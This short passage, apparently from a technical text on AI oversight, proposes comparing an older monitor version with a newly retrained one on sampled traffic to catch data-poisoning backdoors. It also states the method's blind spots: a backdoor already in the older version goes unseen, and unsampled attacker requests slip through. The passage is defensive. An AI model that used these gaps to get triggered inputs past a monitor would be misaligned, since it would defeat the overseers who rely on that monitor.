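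Building a separate monitor from different data roughly doubles the cost of monitoring. A developer who can't afford this can keep the previous version of the monitor and run it on a sample of the traffic. The older version wasn't trained on any poison that arrived with the latest data, so the two versions will classify requests that contain the trigger differently. This comparison won't reveal a backdoor already in the older version, and it works only if the sample includes some of the attacker's requests.
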